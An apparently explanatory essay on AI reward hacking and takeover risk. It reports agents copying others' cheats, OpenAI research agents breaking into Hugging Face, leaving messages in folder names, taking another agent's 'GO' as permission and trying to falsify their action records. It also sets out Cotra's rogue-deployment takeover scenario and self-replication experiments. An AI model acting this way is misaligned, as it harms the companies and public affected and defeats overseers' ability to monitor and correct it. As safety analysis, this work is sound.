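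Seeing other agents cheat can make AI agents much more likely to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, without retraining the models. Many of the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Agents then worked on a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

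But exposure can't fully explain the message board in July. OpenAI had erased the old messages when it rebuilt the server, and agents soon found a new way to leave messages, using folder names. The research model had gone through training while the earlier board was in use, so the habit of leaving messages may have remained in its parameters. To check this, OpenAI would have to run a version of the model from before May on an equally clean server.

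Practice in teamwork may also have taught agents to accept another agent's message as permission. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it judged this unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. In a team exercise, an instruction from another agent is usually legitimate. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate a researcher's suggestion that training in collaboration might explain why agents followed such requests.

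### Knowledge from text and habits from reward

Text prediction probably supplied much of what the agents knew about servers, leaked passwords and how software fails. Reinforcement learning seems to have shaped what they did with that knowledge. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent, and reward accidentally strengthened its probing as well. OpenAI had also taught it to cooperate in one setting, and the agents later cooperated in a different one.

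The agents gained some of their knowledge during the test rather than from either kind of training. Agents read the paper on ExploitGym after they reached the internet, and many learned about working exploits from one another.

OpenAI's analysis doesn't separate the sources of the hacking skill itself. Reward can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally, so the first break-ins during training must have drawn on earlier abilities. Those abilities could have come from pretraining, ordinary programming tasks or security exercises. To separate these sources, OpenAI would have to publish how the base model and later versions did on the same hacking tests.

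The agents' attempts at deception offer a clue about how reward had shaped their behavior. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. The agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full record could have read that too.

Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents wrote their plans openly in their reasoning. They suggest that training may have taught the agents not to worry about doing so, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on a model's reasoning. If so, a developer that started to penalise suspicious reasoning might get agents that make the same plans without writing them down.

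### The effect of instructions and product software

The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their set-up. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that break-ins fell more than a hundredfold when it used the software and standing instructions of its public products. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and prevent harm, while OpenAI tests its research models with shorter, generic ones.

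The size of this effect is hard to judge because OpenAI published the ratio without the two rates it compares. OpenAI also attributes the result to ChatGPT's set-up in one place and to the set-up of Codex, its programming agent, in another.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents can share what they find. If 5% of 20,000 agents would try to break in, ten still would after the reduction. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that let the others begin.

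Instructions alone had a much smaller effect in a study by the security company Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, two of which told them not to cheat. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under some of the warnings, but this could be chance, since each model made only 23 attempts under each set of instructions.

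The two results are compatible because OpenAI counted only break-ins, which are rarer and more obviously forbidden than looking up an answer, and it changed the software as well as the instructions. OpenAI's products can also use a second model to review risky actions before they happen. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on records from the attack, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

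None of these measures removes the skill. A model that breaks in a hundred times less often under good instructions can still break in, and whoever controls the instructions can change them.

### Cheating rates across models

Every developer of leading models uses reinforcement learning, and their models all have chances to cheat. But some models cheat far more than others, which suggests that how much a model cheats depends on how its developer trains it.

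The differences between models' cheating rates were fairly small in tests published in July. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests. In 475 runs of hacking tasks per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. AISI thinks that cheating depends heavily on training techniques, not only on a model's ability. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, cheated least of the five models tested.

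The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, shows a much wider range. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and counted the share of runs in which the agent cheated. It defines cheating broadly. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from the same test reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

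| Model | Runs with cheating, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But rates can vary widely even among one developer's models, and Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The models also differ in size, age and ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. It does show that a model can be among the most capable in the world and still rarely cheat on tasks like these.

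Cheating on small tasks may have wider effects. InternetUA also mentions a study Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

OpenAI is now trying to change what its training rewards by making more use of graders that check how an agent completed a task. These graders also reward the agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the example with sixteen attempts, such a grader could give a score of 1 to the agent that reports the problem and 0 to the one that breaks in, which would reverse the effect of training. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

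The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra might be an early result of these changes, but there is no comparable figure for the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Gray Swan's scenarios are also an easier test than the one in July, when agents spent days on impossible tasks alongside hundreds of others looking for a way to cheat.

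## From separate skills to control of an AI company: Cotra's scenario

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could hack, plan and cooperate, but they lost their access within days. In August 2026 Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, described how a somewhat more capable group might keep its access and end up controlling an AI company. Her scenario has four steps:

1. A group of agents keeps running inside an AI company without permission.
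2. Newer and more capable models join the group.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI agents, including the development of later models.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's systems, which brings military power within the group's reach.

Cotra gave a date only for the first step. She thinks leading agents will probably be capable of it within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. This is not a forecast that they will do it or that a takeover will follow by then. She also wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover. This was a judgment of how far the agents' behaviour had changed, not of elapsed time or the probability of takeover. In a later interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she said she was very unsure when AI would outperform human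 experts across the board.

### A foothold inside the company

METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. The July agents did not quite fit this definition, because OpenAI had started each of them and given it a task and a limited budget. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents had no way to start more. Agents in a rogue deployment would not have those limits. Cotra imagines one with 100 to 10,000 agents, using a small enough share of the company's computing power that nobody notices.

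To set one up, agents would need hacking skill to gain permissions, agency to keep a project going, and enough situational awareness to know who could see and stop them. They would also have to deceive people, at least by hiding.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents had reached this point. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and remove it. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

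The companies could withdraw without anyone being told and could remove their own non-public information. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the published report, and its main conclusion was unflattering to them.

In July, agents gained administrator control inside OpenAI, but they paid little attention to the people watching them. Cotra doubts this will last. The same models give people relationship advice as chatbots, so they know a good deal about how people think. Cotra thinks that if the ExploitGym paper had described human reviewers instead of an automatic scorer, the July agents would probably have put as much effort into fooling people.

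This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. OpenAI has withdrawn the research model, so researchers can't rerun the test with a different paper. Fooling people is also harder to practise than fooling a program, because a person who becomes suspicious can investigate in ways the agents didn't expect. Cotra says the difficulty depends on the company's security, and her six-month estimate assumes it won't improve dramatically.

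### New models join the group

In the second step, the group gets abilities its first members lack from new models, so it doesn't have to develop them itself. AI companies now train new models every few weeks. Cotra imagines the group recruiting these models once they are running or, if it has gained enough access, influencing what they learn in training.

Recruitment requires persuading other AI systems rather than people, and the July agents were good at this. According to Cotra, agents running on a newer model on 19 July also built on earlier agents' work and managed to load altered versions of the test programs, which the earlier agents had tried and failed to do. So a more capable model can finish a project that an earlier model started.

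But all these agents were taking the same test, and many had the same impossible tasks. A new model working on something else would have less reason to join. It might also report the group, particularly if its developer had trained it to distrust unauthorised instructions, as OpenAI is now trying to do. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a conspiracy of copies is less likely to include a dissenter than a conspiracy of people. A model with different training might dissent. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the July agents changed what any later model learned.

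### The company hands over its work

In the third step, if agents do good work, people give them more of it, along with the permissions they need. A rogue group could then gain influence through agents the company had put in charge, without having to break into anything.

This handover has begun. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. If engineers spend as many hours on review as before, each line gets about an eighth as much review time.

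Handing work over to AI also makes a hidden group of agents harder to find. A company with a great many permitted agents has to use AI to keep track of them, as the July investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary models make careless mistakes, so if an agent reviewing the records left out something important, people might not suspect it had done so deliberately.

Writing most of a company's code is far from running the company. People at Anthropic still decide what to build and who gets access to what. AI agents are also much weaker at work that software can't check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a test of open-ended AI research in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected leading agents' papers. A company that relied on such agents to direct its research would probably notice the poor results.

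Cotra doesn't think her argument depends on how quickly better agents might close this gap, because a group that stayed hidden could wait for better models. She concedes that more time would also give people more chances to discover the group.

### Governments come to depend on the systems

Controlling an AI company would not by itself let agents overpower a state, because the company has no army. Cotra expects competition between countries to give the agents military power. If AI systems become better than people at strategy and at directing drones, a country that refuses to use them will fall behind one that does. The agents would then gain military power through systems that governments had chosen to install.

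There is some evidence that the US government is growing more dependent on AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes Anthropic's models as increasingly central to US national security and cites reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. But it also says the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most recent leading models, which suggests that the government has not lost control of the company.

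Armed forces could also depend on a company's model without obeying whoever controls it. Suppose an air force uses a model to schedule repairs, and the model suddenly stops working. Flights might be disrupted for weeks, which would give whoever controlled the model some bargaining power but not control of the aircraft. Gaining that control would require armed forces to let AI systems choose and carry out actions that people could not easily reverse. This step is the furthest from anything seen so far, and it depends less on the systems' skills than on what governments allow.

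### How the skills support one another

Even an impressive skill can achieve little if the next obstacle requires a different one. A group of agents might hack into the company's systems, but without situational awareness they may take the most conspicuous route and set off an alarm. With that awareness they would know to avoid attention, but without agency they could not keep a hidden project going for weeks. If an employee became suspicious anyway, the agents would need to deceive or persuade that person.

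Suppose a plan has to get past four such obstacles, and the agents have a 50% chance at each. If the chances are independent, the plan succeeds about 6% of the time:

$$0.5^4 = 0.0625$$

Making the agents perfect at one of the four only doubles this to 12.5%. Raising all four chances to 80% takes it to 41%. A new model is usually better at many things at once, so the danger from the combination can grow much faster than the score on any single test.

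The skills can also substitute for one another. If agents have a 50% chance of breaking into a system and an independent 20% chance of talking someone into giving them access, they have a 60% chance of getting in. Real obstacles are not independent, though, because a failed attempt to persuade an employee can alert the security team and make the break-in harder.

### Copying itself and paying its own way

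A group of AI agents inside an AI company would not need money or a copy of its own parameters, because the company already runs the model and pays for the computers. Agents that left would need both, which is one reason Cotra worries more about groups inside. Those groups would already be where the most computing power and the newest models are, while agents outside would have to use whatever computers they could find. But a model that kept copying itself across the internet would be harder to switch off, because no one could shut down every copy from a single place.

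Air, Volkov and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told an agent to break into a server, copy a language model and its software onto it, and get the copy running. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own parameters, so they copied a freely available Qwen model instead. The Qwen models copied themselves. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

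| Model | Took control of the server, % | Left a working copy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58 | 33 |

All three Claude models almost always managed the break-in, so hacking skill can't explain the rise from 6% to 81%. The older models failed during the long technical work that followed, which included moving a very large file and getting unfamiliar software to run. The newer models were mainly better at carrying a task through to the end, which a test of hacking alone would not have shown. OpenAI's models improved over the same period, from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

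The copies could also make further copies. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine. Such a population grows only if each copy produces more than one working successor, on average, before someone shuts it down. If a copy makes $n$ attempts and each succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of successors is

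$$R = np$$

At a success rate of 33%, four attempts are enough for growth. At 6%, it takes 17.

Outside the laboratory, the main difficulty would probably be finding enough suitable machines. Air and colleagues gave the agents the name of the target. It had one easily exploited flaw, no defences and the powerful chips needed to run the copy. Few servers on the internet have such chips, and most that do are better protected.

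Anthropic has since tested whether small models could replicate without datacenters. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The devices they consider include smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed for replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

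These tests were far from a real outbreak. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps, and The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. Spread would also be slow, since Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. If doubling took three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month. That would be a serious nuisance, but a thousand television boxes would have very little computing power compared with an AI company.

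Agents could also pay for computers instead of breaking into them. AISI tested models on simplified tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 tasks covering several parts of self-replication, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping their access. AISI saw no model try to replicate without being told to.

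The real internet is harder to operate in than these tasks, and Mythos 5 could not raise the money for a phone number there. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent might support itself by earning cryptocurrency and spending it on computing power, then pay for copies of itself once it had saved enough. The agent would rely on cryptocurrency because it would struggle to open a bank account without a legal identity. It would therefore depend on companies willing to sell to customers they can't identify, and regulators could restrict such sales.

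Air and colleagues point out that developers have relaxed their rules on self-replication even as AI systems have become better at it. Anthropic no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's policy now treats it as a research subject and doesn't delay releases over it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Cotra describes one route to a takeover. Carlsmith's 2021 argument is about whether any such route leads to catastrophe by 2070. It has six premises, and he estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

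| Premise | Estimate in 2021, % | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65 | Capability |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80 | Human incentives |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40 | Motive |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 | Motive and capability |
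| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 | Capability compared with human defences |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 | Values |

Multiplying the estimates gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised this to more than 10%, and when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, he still put the risk in double digits.

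AI progress since 2021 is most relevant to the first two premises. Companies are eager to build and sell capable agents, and models such as Astra arguably already meet the definition of an APS system. Treating both premises as certain and leaving the other four estimates unchanged gives an overall probability of about 10%. The July attack is relevant to the third and fourth premises, since agents sought power that nobody meant them to have, but it caused far less than a trillion dollars in damage.

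Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed far more than these revisions suggest. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, while Thorstad's was 0.00002%. Some critics object that dividing a prediction into many stages tends to make the result too low, because people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%.

The fifth premise is the closest to Cotra's scenario. Carlsmith thought that smaller failures would often alert people in time to prevent larger ones, which is one reason he didn't give the premise a higher probability. Cotra is less hopeful, because more capable agents that wanted to avoid attention might leave much less evidence. OpenAI responded to the July attack with more monitoring and changes to its training, as Carlsmith's reasoning would predict, though this may not have been enough.

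### Do institutions limit what capable AI can do?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI may transform society and will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. For example, even if AI found promising drugs much faster, clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers changed how they test drugs. On this view, an AI system that could do a job that carries power would not automatically be given that job, and society would have time to build defences.

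The objection works well against Cotra's fourth step, because armies buy equipment slowly, and officers, courts and legislatures can refuse to give AI systems certain powers. It is weaker against the first three steps, which take place inside AI companies, because these companies adopt AI faster than almost anyone else and already use their own models for much of their work. Patel thinks superintelligence may be five to ten years away but still finds the scenario very concerning, because a group of agents could establish itself long before then.

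An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), adds that people would want a system to prove itself in less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions. That safeguard is sensible when people choose whether to trust a system, but the July agents took access that nobody had granted them. A system could also behave well in minor jobs and badly in major ones, particularly if it could tell them apart.

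Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are even more sceptical. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence would not bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". The agents on the July message board wasted much of their effort despite their rules and coordinators, which gives this argument some support. But they still broke into Hugging Face, and badly run human organisations have gained plenty of power.

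### Do agents that chase a score have lasting aims?

Cotra's scenario requires agents that pursue a goal for months or years, but the July agents were mostly trying to pass a test. An agent with that goal seems to have no reason to influence what happens after it submits its answer, let alone to seek control of an army.

Cotra replies that the first group would not need a lasting aim of its own. Agents stuck on impossible tasks would benefit from a second group whose only job was to help them cheat. This second group would have no test to submit and no budget to run out. Over time, groups that kept themselves going and brought in better models would outlast those that didn't, so groups could come to work at surviving even though nobody had set that as a goal.

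The agents of 19 July continued others' work, but that work still served the same test. Nobody has seen a group of agents carry on after its original purpose was gone. This may be the weakest point in the scenario, because a group could have all the skills to take over a company and still stop once it had achieved that purpose.

Patel's critics also complain that it is misleading to describe computer code as wanting anything. Cotra answers with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had goals when that helps to predict what it will do. People do this with companies as well as animals. She accepts that AI systems may have very different motives from people's, much as ants cooperate in ways that people never would. The complaint is therefore a good reason not to assume that the agents would want power for the reasons a person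 would, but it doesn't make them less dangerous.

### Harm without a takeover attempt

AI could also cause disaster without trying to take over. Security experts interviewed about the Palisade experiment for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting alone. A criminal can supply the lasting goal that the agents lack, along with money, a bank account and a legal identity. The models that copied themselves in the experiment are free to download, and users can remove their safety training.

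*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route that requires neither criminals nor rebellious agents. Governments listen to their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If AI did all of this, a government could ignore its citizens with few consequences. Companies and governments might then hand over one job after another to AI, each for sensible reasons, until people had little influence over either.

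This changes how much Cotra's first two steps matter. If people hand over enough authority, a hidden group would make the outcome worse, but removing the group would not restore people's power. A society that kept people in charge of its companies and armed forces would be harder to take over, even if some agents escaped oversight.
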